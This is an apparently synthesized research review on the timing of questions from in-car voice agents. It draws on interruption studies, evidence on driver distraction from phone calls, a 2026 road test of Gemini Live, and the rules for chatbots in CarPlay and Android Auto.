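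Few systems can measure a user's pupils. *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2006) instead used facts about the task, such as how large a step the person had just finished, how much they had to remember for the next step and how difficult that step would be. A model based on these facts predicted fairly accurately how long people took to resume a task after an interruption, even for tasks it had not been built on. Someone still had to describe the steps of each task in advance.

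*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that finds breakpoints from what people do on the computer, without a description of the task. In a test with 16 people, half wrote programs and half drew diagrams for about two hours, and each received 16 notifications. When notifications waited for the next breakpoint instead of arriving immediately, people reported 20 percent less frustration and responded 25 percent faster once a notification appeared. The software achieved this even though it detected only 59 percent of breakpoints in programming and 52 percent in diagram editing. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports that the software was less good at telling major breakpoints from minor ones, so participants had to label them afterwards.

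The faster response came after an average delay of about 90 seconds, so people still got the information later overall. Oasis also has a time limit, and Iqbal and Bailey recommend values from 114 seconds for the smallest breakpoints to 190 seconds for the largest. Participants wanted messages about their current task while they were still working on it, and general news only after they had left it.

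### Smart glasses that model working memory

Office software can follow a person's work through keystrokes and open windows, but smart glasses lack these signals when the wearer is working with their hands. ProMemAssist (2025), a prototype assistant for smart glasses, instead estimates what the wearer has in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. According to the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), the system recognises nearby objects through a camera and transcribes speech, using both to update a model of what the wearer has recently seen and heard. An update can prompt the system to draft a spoken message.

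A separate program then weighs how important and relevant the message is against two kinds of harm. The message might push something else out of working memory (displacement), or the wearer might confuse it with something already there (interference). For instance, someone trying to remember a measurement could forget it after hearing another number. The program delivers the message, holds it and reconsiders later, or discards it. Bounded deferral, by contrast, guarantees that every message arrives.

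In a test with tabletop tasks, ProMemAssist was more selective about sending messages than a baseline that replaced its memory model with instructions to a language model. Selectivity helps only if the wearer didn't need the withheld messages. The memory model can also only guess what the wearer has in mind, because people forget things they have just looked at and think about things they can't see. Wearers could ignore a suggestion, but they couldn't tell the system to speak less often or about fewer things.

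*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* also covers Satori, which uses a plan of the task to find checkpoints, much like breakpoints, and lets wearers confirm a step by voice or by pinching their fingers. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses first-person video to score the timing and content of an assistant's help. Video can show whether a message came at the right point in a task, but not how much it would have disturbed the person. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) argues that future glasses should learn when to ask, wait, warn or act, and account for how easily the user can reverse an action.

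### From the desk to the road

An office worker can stop typing to read a message and return to an unchanged document, but a driver usually can't stop, and the road changes while they listen. The times in Iqbal and Bailey's experiments have no direct equivalent in a car, because the driver never leaves the main task and so never resumes it. The office figures for busy spells don't apply to drivers either, because the office workers could end a spell by changing what they were doing, whereas a driver's busy spells depend largely on traffic. Even in a 43-second wait, a car at 50 km/h travels about 600 metres, which may take it well past the point where the routes to the two Bergheims split.

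McFarlane's game is closer to driving because it could not be paused. Drivers would probably also benefit from choosing their own moment, since they can see a junction coming and often know better than the software when they will be through it. An agent could play a short tone to signal that it has a question, then ask it when the driver says "go ahead". But the matching tasks hid the game completely and arrived every three or four seconds, whereas spoken questions are rare and leave the road in view. McFarlane called for tests with less frequent interruptions. Some drivers would put off the question until it was too late, as some players did with the matching tasks.

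The guarantee in bounded deferral is the hardest part to transfer. When the limit runs out, the system interrupts someone who has been busy the whole time. In an office this is mostly a nuisance, but in a car it could mean a question in the middle of a difficult merge. The formula still works if the penalty for interrupting is high enough, but the result may then be to wait indefinitely. When time runs out, an in-car agent could instead drop an unprompted message, as ProMemAssist does, or act on its best guess about a request, as LookOut's rule would recommend when a question is too disruptive.

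Breakpoints probably apply in part to driving. Iqbal and Bailey suggest that a car could hold notifications until the driver has finished a turn, stopped at a light or reached a steady speed, though it would also have to consider traffic and weather. Researchers have since studied when to give drivers messages. Finishing one step of a drive does not always make the next one easy, because a turn can lead straight to a pedestrian crossing and a light can turn green while the driver is still answering.

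All of these studies dealt with unprompted messages. A clarifying question is most like the messages about a current task, which the people who tested Oasis wanted to get early. Holding back information can also make people look for it, as drivers seemed to do when they glanced more at slow voice systems. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had office workers turn off email alerts, some checked their email less often, but others checked it more.

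## Phone conversations while driving: laboratory tests against crash records

Holding a question until the road is quiet is worthwhile only if asking it sooner would interfere with driving. Most of the evidence on this concerns phone calls. In experiments, people who talk on a hands-free phone react later and miss more of what is in front of them. But in video recordings of everyday driving, people who talk hands-free crash no more often than usual. A designer's choice between holding back most questions and asking freely therefore depends on which evidence they trust.

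### Talking and missed signals

David Strayer, a psychologist at the University of Utah, has led much of the experimental work. In *Driven to Distraction*, Strayer and Johnston (2001) had 48 students use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, a rough stand-in for steering. Every 10 to 20 seconds the target flashed red or green, and the students had to press a brake button if it was red. For 15 minutes, some listened to the radio while the others discussed a news story by phone. Talking by phone more than doubled their chance of missing a red light, though misses were still uncommon, and slowed their reactions to the red lights they did see. Hands-free phones were no better than handheld ones. The radio did no measurable harm, and neither did an audiobook in a follow-up with 16 people who had clearly been paying attention to it.

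In a second experiment, 24 students either repeated words they heard over the phone or answered each one with a new word that began with its last letter ("molar", then "robot"). Thinking of new words reliably made their tracking worse, especially on a harder course, but repeating words did not. "Which Bergheim?" probably falls between these tasks in difficulty, because the driver has to choose an answer but already knows both names. If so, a question that offers the options ("Anna or Ben?") should take less thought than an open one ("Where exactly?").

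A phone conversation can impair drivers even when they keep their eyes on the road. *Cell Phone Induced Perceptual Impairments During Simulated Driving* (Strayer, Drews and colleagues) reports that people deep in a phone conversation were more than twice as likely to miss traffic signals that appeared exactly where they were looking.

### The AAA workload scale

These experiments used different tasks and measures, which made it hard to compare a phone call with, say, dictating a message. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile*, built a common scale for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US road-safety charity. They tested seven activities in a laboratory, in a driving simulator and in a car on residential streets, with 32 to 38 people in each experiment. They converted reaction times, workload ratings and other measures to standard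 units and averaged them. Driving with no other activity was set as 1, and a deliberately exhausting task called OSPAN, in which people memorise words while checking sums, as 5. An activity with an average of x then scores:

1 + 4 × (x − driving alone) / (OSPAN − driving alone)

Listening to the radio scored 1.21, a hands-free call 2.27, talking to a passenger 2.33, and using a voice system for messages 3.06, even though that system never misheard. A score of 3 means the load is halfway between driving with no other task and OSPAN. It does not correspond to any particular crash risk.

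Real voice assistants often scored higher. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, tested 257 drivers aged 21 to 70 in ten car models from 2015. At set points on a 4.3-kilometre suburban loop, the drivers told the car to call a contact, dial a number or tune the radio. The average score was 3.34, with cars ranging from 2.37 (Chevrolet Equinox) to 4.57 (Mazda 6). The drivers then took the cars home and practised for five days, but their DRT responses during voice tasks were still 42 percent slower than when they only drove. The load was greatest for older drivers and for slow or confusing systems.

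In an earlier test by the same group, Apple's Siri scored above 4. The researchers attributed the gap between Siri and the error-free message system largely to Siri's mistakes and its need for exact phrasing. A short clarifying question could therefore reduce a driver's total load if it prevents a failed command and a second attempt.

### Load that outlasts the exchange

Strayer and colleagues also examined DRT responses between voice tasks, when drivers were only driving. Responses remained slower than in ordinary driving for up to 27 seconds after a task ended.

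| Time since the exchange ended | Load on the AAA scale | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5 | 42 metres |
| 6 seconds | 4 | 83 metres |
| 9 seconds | 3 | 125 metres |
| 15 seconds | 2 | 208 metres |
| 27 seconds | 1 | 375 metres |

Most of the recovery happens early. On the researchers' fitted curve, response times fall by about 12 percent each time the interval since the exchange doubles.

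Suppose asking about Bergheim and hearing the answer takes four seconds. The agent has to start 19 seconds before a junction, or about 260 metres away at 50 km/h, for the load to fall to 2 by the time the car arrives, and 31 seconds before for the load to disappear. The loop in the experiment had ten stop signs and traffic lights, about one every 39 seconds at the speed limit. An agent that required full recovery before each one would have about eight seconds between junctions to start a question. It makes more sense to weigh the lingering load less heavily when the junction is farther away than to forbid questions altogether.

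Red lights are also imperfect breakpoints. Strayer and colleagues warn that the effects of dialing or texting at a red light are likely to continue after it turns green. A question at the start of a long red light should do less harm than one just before it turns green, but the agent would need data on how long the light will last.

The 27 seconds is probably too long for a short question. The voice tasks in the study had several steps and averaged nearly 38 seconds in the slowest car before practice. InformationWeek's *Siri, Cortana* gives up to 15 seconds for moderately distracting systems. With 257 drivers, even a slight slowing can be statistically significant. The drivers also knew another task was coming, which may explain some of the slowing. The researchers excluded turns from the analysis, so the data do not show how drivers coped with junctions.

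Other evidence suggests that the lingering load is not limited to these cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reported a similar effect after drivers used smartphone assistants, and Bock and colleagues found in an experiment that distraction affected braking for about 11.5 seconds.

### What the cameras recorded

Few researchers dispute that conversation slows drivers' reactions in experiments. *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (Caird, Simmons and colleagues, 2018) combined 106 experiments from 93 studies. According to a more recent review by Monk and colleagues, the combined results showed that conversation moderately slowed reactions to hazards and reduced the share of targets that drivers detected, with similar effects for phone calls and conversations with passengers. Researchers disagree about whether these effects cause crashes.

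In naturalistic studies, researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record their ordinary driving. When there is a crash, analysts watch the video to see what the driver was doing in the few seconds before it. They do the same for random samples of uneventful driving, then compare the two.

Suppose the driver was talking hands-free in 30 of 1,000 recorded crashes and in 600 of 20,000 recorded samples of uneventful driving. The odds of talking are 30 to 970 before a crash and 600 to 19,400 otherwise. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1, so talking was no more common before crashes than at other times. Because crashes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk of crashing while talking divided by the risk while not talking.

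The result depends on which drivers the researchers compare with those who were talking. Some of the drivers who were not talking were drowsy, drunk or texting. Suppose researchers exclude them and keep only alert, attentive and sober drivers, known as "model drivers". If that leaves 300 of the 970 crashes and 10,000 of the 19,400 ordinary samples, the odds ratio becomes (30/300) / (600/10,000), or 1.67. The talking drivers have not been screened in the same way. If some of them were also drowsy or doing something else, the higher ratio includes the effect of that as well as any effect of the conversation.

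This matters for the best-known recent result, which comes from a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute analysis of recordings of 3,454 drivers, reported in the trade magazine FenderBender (2019). Mainly mental activities, most of them interactions with passengers, had a raised odds ratio compared with model driving but not compared with all driving. Talking on a hands-free phone had no raised odds ratio. Using a handheld phone raised the risk to between 2 and 3.5 times that of model drivers.

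Monk and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, conclude from this and other naturalistic studies that only visual-manual distraction increases crash risk. However, *The Effects of Cognitive Executive Load on Driving Crashes and Near-Crashes* found higher odds ratios when drivers combined two mentally demanding tasks than when they did one, though only among young drivers.

An older study of phone records points more strongly the other way. As Strayer and Johnston recount, Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997) found that 24 percent of 699 people who had been in crashes had used their phone in the ten minutes before. They estimated that phone use quadrupled the risk of a crash, with no reliable advantage for hands-free phones. Phone records are a cruder guide than video because a call may have ended minutes before the crash. Strayer and Johnston also raise two other explanations, which video can't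 fully rule out either. People who phone while driving may take more risks in general, and someone who is upset may both drive badly and call a friend.

### Why slower reactions may not lead to more crashes

Drivers may make up for the distraction. According to Monk and colleagues, they can leave a longer gap to the car ahead, slow down or stop talking during a difficult manoeuvre. They can also wait for an easy stretch of road before calling someone. A naturalistic study includes the benefit of all these choices, whereas in an experiment the researcher usually decides when the driver talks. But compensation has limits. In the simulator test for the AAA scale, people left a longer gap under heavier load but still braked later than the extra distance could explain.

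Conversation may also help drivers who are bored or sleepy. *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping* (Markkula and Engström, 2017) describes drowsiness and cognitive load as having opposite effects on lane keeping. If a call reduces risk on an empty motorway at night and raises it in town, the overall odds ratio could be close to 1 even though calls affect risk on both roads. A driver answering a question at a junction could still be at higher risk. This explanation is plausible, but researchers would need separate estimates for dull and busy roads to confirm it.

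Small effects are hard to detect because there are so few crashes. In the example with 30 talking drivers among 1,000 crashes, the odds ratio is 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.69 to 1.45. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a decrease of about 31 percent to an increase of about 45 percent in the odds of a crash. The estimate would be far less precise for clarifying questions. If they took up a thousandth of all driving time, a sample of this size would include about one crash during a question, and the interval would run from roughly 0.13 to 7.5.

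Video labeling can also miss the effects of short exchanges, because analysts typically look at about six seconds around the crash. If the agent's question ended ten seconds before the crash, they would count the driver as undistracted, even if some mental load remained. This hardly affects the estimate for a twenty-minute phone call, because most of the exposure is during the call. With a four-second question, most of the affected time may come after it ends.

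### Practised and unpractised responses

Another explanation is that the experiments tested the wrong responses. Engström, Markkula, Victor and colleagues (2017) proposed the cognitive control hypothesis in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*. Under this hypothesis, cognitive load harms the parts of driving that need deliberate control but not those that have become automatic. A response becomes automatic when people practise it often and the same signal always requires the same action.

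By this definition, braking for an object that is rapidly getting bigger in the windscreen is automatic, because the driver nearly always has to brake to avoid a collision. Pressing a DRT button is not automatic, because few people have done it before. Braking when the car ahead shows its brake lights is not automatic either, because drivers often see brake lights without needing to brake. This could explain why braking was slower in the experiment by Levy, Pashler and Boer, in which the signal was a brake light.

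*Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses* (Engström, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) describes several experiments that fit the hypothesis. In one simulator study, the lead car braked with its brake lights switched off, and cognitive load slowed drivers' reactions only when something further ahead had given them a warning. In another, load delayed the response to an obstacle behind a bend only when a road sign had warned of it. A third found that load slowed responses to the detection response task (DRT) but not to pedestrians who suddenly appeared. Engström and colleagues knew of no study with realistic hazards in which load had delayed braking for an unexpected, rapidly approaching object.

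Their hypothesis also explains why the measured delay varies so much. Across ten conditions from earlier experiments, the average braking time in milliseconds depended on h, the gap to the car ahead in seconds:

Without load: 445h + 286

With load: 882h − 112

Distraction delays a driver's response by only 39 milliseconds at a following gap of one second, but by 476 milliseconds at two seconds. An undistracted driver can respond to the brake lights straight away, while a distracted driver responds only once the car ahead looks larger, which takes longer if it is further away. So the delay is greatest when the driver has the most room to spare, which could be why it seldom ends in a crash.

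Engström and colleagues turned this idea into a simulation in which evidence for braking builds up over time:

dA/dt = w₁θ′ + w₂b + c + noise

The simulated driver brakes when A reaches 1. θ′ is how quickly the image of the car ahead is growing, b becomes 1 when that car's brake lights come on, and the weights w₁ and w₂ represent the strength of each habit. c is the boost from deliberate attention, which cognitive load sets to zero. Because w₂ is small, the brake lights alone can't bring A to 1 under load, so the driver brakes only once θ′ is large enough.

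The simulation shows that the mechanism could produce the pattern, but the researchers fitted it to the same results it was meant to explain. They also had to estimate some of the gaps because the original papers did not report them fully. The hypothesis could become circular if "automatic" meant "unaffected by load". Engström and colleagues avoid this by defining automaticity through practice and consistency, so researchers can in principle predict which responses load will harm before they test them.

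Even if the hypothesis is right, it does little to justify an agent talking at junctions. Judging whether a gap in traffic is big enough, using a sign to anticipate a hazard and choosing a lane on an unfamiliar route all require deliberate control. In the road test for the AAA scale, drivers made fewer complete checks to the left and right at stop signs and pedestrian crossings as their load increased. A driver may still brake for a cyclist who appears directly ahead but fail to look for one approaching from the side.

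A very demanding conversation may still make driving more dangerous. In the simulator study by Fredriksson and colleagues, students had no collisions while driving in silence but averaged 2.3 per ten-minute drive during the hardest conversation. They had nothing to lose in a simulated crash, and the conversation was continuous, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of a single question.

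### What attention cost a designer could defend

The evidence sets only rough limits on how much crash risk a question adds by taking the driver's attention. The added risk can be measured as the number of extra seconds of ordinary driving that would carry the same risk. If hands-free talk has an odds ratio of 1, as most naturalistic studies suggest, that number is zero. A pessimistic estimate applies the fourfold risk from the phone records to the four-second exchange and all 27 seconds of lingering load. Each of those 31 seconds then adds as much risk as three seconds of ordinary driving, for a total of 93 seconds. Without the lingering load, the total is 12 seconds.

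These figures can be compared with the extra driving that a wrong guess causes. If a wrong destination leads to a ten-minute (600-second) detour, guessing with a 30 percent chance of error adds 180 seconds of driving on average. On an ordinary road, asking about Bergheim is therefore safer than guessing, even at the pessimistic end of the range and without counting the driver's wasted time.

The uncertainty matters much more at a busy junction. If every second there is ten times as risky as usual, the added risk from asking could be anywhere from zero to 930 seconds, and the evidence doesn't show whether asking or guessing is safer. Waiting until the road is quiet lowers the upper limit to 93 seconds. A designer can therefore justify waiting without settling the dispute, as long as the delay does little harm. The penalties of 4 and 1 in the earlier example are in the right order, but none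 of these studies establishes their ratio.

The zero at the bottom of the range comes from drivers who largely chose when to talk. They could put off a call until after a roundabout, or stop speaking halfway through a sentence. When an agent chooses the moment, the driver is more like the participants in Strayer's experiments, who had to start a task when the researcher told them to. Those experiments are therefore a better model of such an agent than of ordinary phone calls.

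An immediate clarifying question keeps some of the protection drivers get from choosing when to talk, since the driver has just chosen to make a request. A deferred question loses that protection, because the agent decides when the road is quiet enough and may be wrong. The driver can ignore the question, but only after hearing it and deciding to. A designer who wants to use the lower estimates for deferred questions should let drivers choose when to hear them, for instance with the tone described earlier. Otherwise, the higher estimates are easier to defend.

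## The 2026 road test of Gemini Live

The experiments on phone calls and older voice systems didn't measure how much load today's chatbots add. In January 2026, Monk and colleagues reported a test on public roads of Gemini Live, the spoken conversation mode of Google's Gemini chatbot. Drivers missed about as many signals while talking to it as on a hands-free phone call. Long conversations were no more demanding from moment to moment than short ones. If that is right, an extra clarifying question mostly prolongs a driver's load without making it heavier.

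### The drive and the tasks

The researchers recruited 32 drivers around Bowie, Maryland, and excluded six because of driving problems, equipment failures or sessions that ended early. That should leave 26, but the published breakdown (three men and three women in each of four age groups) adds up to 24, which was also the target sample size. The results therefore probably come from 24 people, although the abstract gives 32. Participants were 18 to 60 years old, and all used a voice assistant at least three times a week.

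Each person drove a Chevrolet Trailblazer for a little over an hour on a route that avoided highways and had few stop signs or traffic lights. The speed limit never exceeded 45 mph (72 km/h), and the researchers chose start times with little traffic. The car's screen showed directions throughout, and spoken directions were turned off.

In the easiest of the five tasks, drivers only followed these directions. In the phone task, they chatted hands-free with a remote experimenter. In a "single-turn" exchange with Gemini Live, they said something that needed only one reply, then ended the session. In a "multi-turn" conversation, they went back and forth at least twice and stopped when they liked. They could choose the topics or take a suggestion. The hardest task was OSPAN, the mix of sums and word memory that marks the top of the AAA scale.

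The researchers used the DRT to measure cognitive load and eye-tracking glasses to record glances at the car's screen.

| Task | Approximate length | Signals missed | Average glance at screen | Total time looking at screen | Average look at road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions only | 5 minutes | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 1.5 minutes | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
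| Gemini Live, single-turn | 35 seconds | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Gemini Live, multi-turn | 2 minutes | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
| OSPAN | 6 minutes | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 19.1 s |

### Missed signals

Talking to Gemini Live raised the share of missed signals by 14 to 16 percentage points compared with following directions, the easiest task, and a phone call raised it by 14. The demanding OSPAN task raised it by 24, so each kind of conversation had more than half the effect of OSPAN.

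Monk and colleagues conclude that both kinds of Gemini talk were less demanding than OSPAN. The difference in misses from OSPAN was statistically significant for multi-turn talk but not for single-turn talk. Response times averaged 886 milliseconds with directions only, 989 in multi-turn talk and 1,034 during OSPAN. The last two did not differ reliably, so response times don't establish that multi-turn talk was less demanding.

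The similarity between Gemini and a phone call also does not prove that the two are equally demanding. The researchers acknowledge that the DRT separates light from heavy load well but distinguishes poorly between moderate loads. Drivers missed 1.4 percentage points more signals in single-turn exchanges than on the phone, and the published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 points fewer to 7 points more. At the upper end, a single-turn exchange would add 1.5 times as much load as a phone call does.

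Drivers also missed more than a quarter of the signals in the easiest task. In the simulator study by Fredriksson and colleagues, students driving in silence missed only 7 percent. Real traffic and the need to check the directions could explain some of the gap. But if drivers sometimes failed to feel the vibration, those misses were unrelated to load and would make differences between the tasks harder to detect.

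Drivers hardly noticed the extra load. Their median rating for mental effort, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1 for directions, phone calls and Gemini Live, although they missed about 50% more signals when they talked. Monk and colleagues write that ratings closely tracked the other measures, but this is true only for OSPAN. As with the older voice systems, a penalty based on drivers' own ratings would probably be too low.

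### The glance limits

The US carmakers' association, then called the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, also limits the average glance to two seconds, but it allows 20 seconds in total, compared with NHTSA's 12. For a task to meet NHTSA's 12-second limit, at least 85 percent of the people in a test must average less than that.

Every task in the Gemini study was far below two seconds per glance. Only single-turn talk met the 12-second criterion. Multi-turn talk averaged less than 12 seconds, but too many drivers went over. Multi-turn talk and phone calls met the industry's 20-second limit.

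Monk and colleagues attribute the high total glance time to the length of the tasks, since even five minutes of following directions produced 16.5 seconds of glances. They think it matters more that drivers look back at the road for long enough between glances, and cite research in which six seconds was enough to rebuild a picture of the traffic. The average look at the road lasted longer than six seconds in every task except single-turn talk.

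So the only task that met NHTSA's limit is the one their argument doesn't cover. Drivers spent about 16 percent of a single-turn exchange looking at the screen, compared with 8 percent of a multi-turn conversation. Opening Gemini Live took two taps, which take up a larger share of a 35-second task than of a longer one. A clarifying question in an open conversation needs no more taps, but a driver who has to start again after a wrong guess may need to repeat them.

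A long look at the road is also weak evidence that the driver is noticing what is there. The longest looks came during OSPAN, when drivers missed the most signals. People under heavy load may stare ahead and, as in Strayer's phone experiments, miss what is in front of them.

### Still no guidelines for voice

NHTSA wrote its limits for screens and buttons. It planned three phases of guidelines and issued the first, for built-in devices, as voluntary advice in 2013. Some commenters on the draft had asked NHTSA to cover voice systems as soon as possible. In 2016 the agency proposed a second phase for phones and other portable devices. The third phase was to cover voice, but Monk and colleagues note that NHTSA had not published it.

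In a 2026 notice, *Modern Voice Command Interfaces*, NHTSA seeks approval for a study of how voice systems affect distraction and workload. The agency first announced the plan in February and received four comments. Any guidelines based on the results would come later.

In one of the comments, *CR comments to NHTSA on proposed information collection*, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports warns that the planned study may make voice systems look better than they are, because participants will use a system they know in a car they drive regularly. It adds that trials without errors are unrepresentative, since NHTSA's earlier research found errors in many exchanges.

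The same criticism applies to the Gemini study. Participants practised every task on the road beforehand. They also practised every task in a parked car, except following directions. When a lost connection, a driving mistake or unusually difficult traffic spoiled a trial, the researchers replaced it with a practice trial. This gives a cleaner estimate of the load from ordinary conversation, but it leaves out some of the moments when an agent would most need to decide whether to ask or wait.

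### Whether another question adds to the load

Monk and colleagues tested whether load built up in conversations of up to 14 turns and six minutes. Neither misses nor response times on the DRT rose with the number of turns or elapsed time.

A four-second clarifying question coincides with roughly one DRT signal. If the chance of missing that signal rises from 29 to 43 percent, the driver misses about one extra signal for every seven questions. By this estimate, three questions in a row would do three times the harm of one.

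The estimate also affects the choice between asking immediately and waiting. In the study of cars from 2015, load lingered for up to 27 seconds after a voice task. A driver who has just said "Take me to Bergheim" therefore still has to recover from that request. An immediate four-second question delays the recovery by four seconds, whereas the same question two minutes later adds four seconds of talk and a second recovery. If the road stays equally quiet, asking immediately causes less load in total. Under the earlier pessimistic assumption that load quadruples the risk, the immediate question adds as much risk as 12 seconds of ordinary driving, and the later one adds as much as 93 seconds. Waiting is still better if the driver is at a junction.

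This reasoning depends on load staying level as a conversation goes on, and the study could have missed an increase. Drivers chose when to stop talking, so if they tended to stop when the conversation or the road became difficult, the conversations that reached a tenth turn were the easy ones. The analysis was also exploratory, and a small rise is hard to detect because the DRT is weak at measuring moderate loads.

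The conversations were also easier in one way than a clarifying exchange. Someone chatting about a film can answer vaguely or change the subject, but a driver asked "Which Bergheim?" must choose correctly or the car will go the wrong way. A driver comparing two unfamiliar addresses might well be under more load than one listening to a story. The researchers counted turns without separating Gemini's questions from its answers.

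The test took place on quiet roads, which is a more serious limitation. When a student driver stopped abruptly in front of the test car, the experimenter paused the conversation until the participant felt able to continue. An in-car agent would have to recognise such a moment by itself, and the study doesn't show what happens if it fails to.

Participants had to start each task when told to, as in Strayer's experiments. The results may therefore be less favourable to Gemini than everyday use would be, and they apply best to questions whose timing the agent chooses.

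Two of the five researchers work at Google and the other three at Exponent, a consultancy. Google paid for the study, helped plan it and had a say in submitting it for publication. The paper does report unwelcome results, including the failure to meet the 12-second limit. Its conclusion that the findings support "safe deployment" needs more caution, because the study did not measure crashes or responses to hazards. The researchers reason that Gemini is about as demanding as a hands-free call and that such calls don't raise crash risk. The second claim is one side of the older dispute over phone conversations.

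Even with these limits, the study offers some support for asking one short question on a quiet road when a wrong guess would lead to a longer exchange, but almost no support for asking several questions in heavy traffic.

### Steadier driving with a ChatGPT-based agent

*ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a simulator experiment, seems at first to go further and suggest that conversation improves driving. Its 40 participants, whose average age was 24, each completed three drives of about 15 minutes: one with no agent, one with an agent that made only scripted remarks, and one with CARA, an agent that used ChatGPT and could hold a conversation. Each drive included four incidents, such as a dog running into the road or a car cutting in.

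With CARA, forward acceleration varied 15 percent less, sideways acceleration 22 percent less and lane position 16 percent less than with no agent. Driving was also steadier than with the scripted agent. Of the 39 people who gave a usable first preference, 25 chose CARA and 12 chose to have no agent.

Steadier driving may not be safer, since earlier studies found that drivers under cognitive load can keep their lane better while braking later. The experiment did not include the DRT, and the published comparisons cover steadiness but not how quickly people reacted to the dog or the car. The steadier lane keeping could therefore be a benefit of the conversation or a sign of the load it caused.

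The drive was also easy in some ways, since the route had no turns and nobody had to talk to CARA. Apart from an introduction and a comforting remark after each incident, which a human operator triggered, CARA stayed silent until the driver said "Hey, CARA". Bond and colleagues suggest that people may have saved their conversations for undemanding moments. If so, the result fits the Gemini study, in which talking on command did increase load. It supports leaving the timing to the driver more than it supports letting an agent ask questions at any time.

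Few of the conversations involved the kind of request that needs clarifying. Of 251 remarks that the researchers sorted by topic, only 10 asked the agent to do something, such as play music or turn on the air conditioning, while 98 were general questions and 63 concerned the drive itself. Drivers asked whether they could overtake the car ahead and whether it was all right to honk. An agent can't delay answering such questions for half a minute, and a question in return could arrive just as the driver has to act.

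### Zoe, an agent for sleepy drivers

Sometimes the driver has too little to do. In *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025), Cockram, Yu and colleagues tested an agent called Zoe in a car that drove itself around a closed rural track in Australia. The driver could take their hands off the wheel but had to be ready to take over when the car requested it.

Forty people watched videos for 35 minutes as the car drove, then sat through seven laps with nothing to do. Zoe started a two-minute conversation with 25 of them on the sixth lap, asking questions such as "What can you see around us?" The other 15 had no conversation. Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 at the start, before the conversation and after it.

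| Group | Start | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Zoe | 3.16 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Without Zoe | 3.13 | 4.07 | 4.67 |

People who talked to Zoe felt almost as awake as they had at the start, while the others grew sleepier, and this difference was significant. The last rating came soon after the conversation, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. The experiment also didn't compare conversation with music or a simple chime, so it can't show that conversation itself woke people up.

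Feeling awake matters mainly if it helps someone take control of the car. The experiment ended with a request to take over, but Cockram and colleagues left the results out of their paper. They cite an earlier study of a simpler voice agent, in which drivers who had the agent were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully.

The findings suggest that a question may not always make a driver less attentive. On a monotonous road, it may leave a drowsy driver more alert, which would offset or even outweigh the distraction. An in-car agent could take that into account when it decides whether to ask about Bergheim at once. But most of the evidence from Zoe concerns people who were not steering, and several participants said that such an agent could distract them, particularly if they had to drive. One person touched the steering wheel when Zoe first spoke, apparently mistaking the voice for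 a request to take over. In a self-driving car, an agent's question must sound clearly different from an urgent warning.

### Which chatbots run in cars

Drivers can use most of the main chatbots through CarPlay, Apple's system for running iPhone apps on a car's screen. Apple created a category for spoken chatbots in February 2026, according to AppleInsider. By September, CarPlay supported ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Meta AI and Claude, as Hall (2026) reported in *CarPlay now works with five major chatbot apps*. Google's Gemini app followed in November, according to Holt (2026) in *Google brings the Gemini app to Apple CarPlay*.

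Apple has to approve each chatbot. Android Authority reports that the apps must rely mainly on voice and should not answer with text or images. They can't listen for a wake word, so the driver has to open them on the screen. An Apple employee also tells developers in *Entitlement review and monetization* not to make drivers handle their iPhones.

Google's equivalent, Android Auto, has Gemini built in. Drivers can start it by saying "Hey Google" or pressing a button on the steering wheel, according to DRIVEN Car Guide's *Google's Gemini AI assistant rolls into Android Auto*. Google's rules for apps in cars, *Car app quality*, have no separate category for other companies' chatbots. MovilZona's *ChatGPT en Android Auto* (2026) confirms that the system still had no ChatGPT app at the end of November. For apps that people use while driving, Google bans animation and automatically scrolling text,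 and allows only notifications relevant to the driver's needs.

These rules affect how an agent can ask a question. If a CarPlay chatbot can't show the two Bergheim addresses, it has to read them out, and the driver has to remember them. If the driver gives permission, Gemini can search their emails (Dnistran, *Google's Gemini AI Assistant Now Works On Apple CarPlay*), so it might not need to ask. Google's published criteria set no limit on how many questions an assistant may ask or how close to a junction it may ask them.

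## Predicting when a driver is willing to be spoken to

An agent that waits for a better moment has to be able to recognise one. Several research teams have trained programs to do this by recording many moments of driving, labelling each as good or bad for talking, and using the program to search for signals that separate the two. The choice of label matters as much as the signals, because "interruptibility" can mean that a driver is willing to be spoken to or that they can cope with it, and one can be true without the other.

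### Asking drivers on the road

In *Is Now A Good Time?*, Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues (2019) used drivers' own answers as labels. Sixty-three people drove a 25.8-kilometre loop of highway, suburban and city roads in a Toyota Prius fitted with cameras and sensors. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recorded voice asked "Is now a good time?" The researchers had told drivers to imagine that the car had non-critical information for them, and to answer yes or no, or stay silent if answering felt unsafe. The car never gave them any information, so drivers who said yes didn't have to listen to anything further.

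Drivers said yes 2,130 times out of 2,734 (78 percent) and no 545 times. The drives took place outside rush hour, which probably raised the share of yeses. Some drivers said yes every time, and several said yes less than half the time. Age, gender and driving experience made no significant difference.

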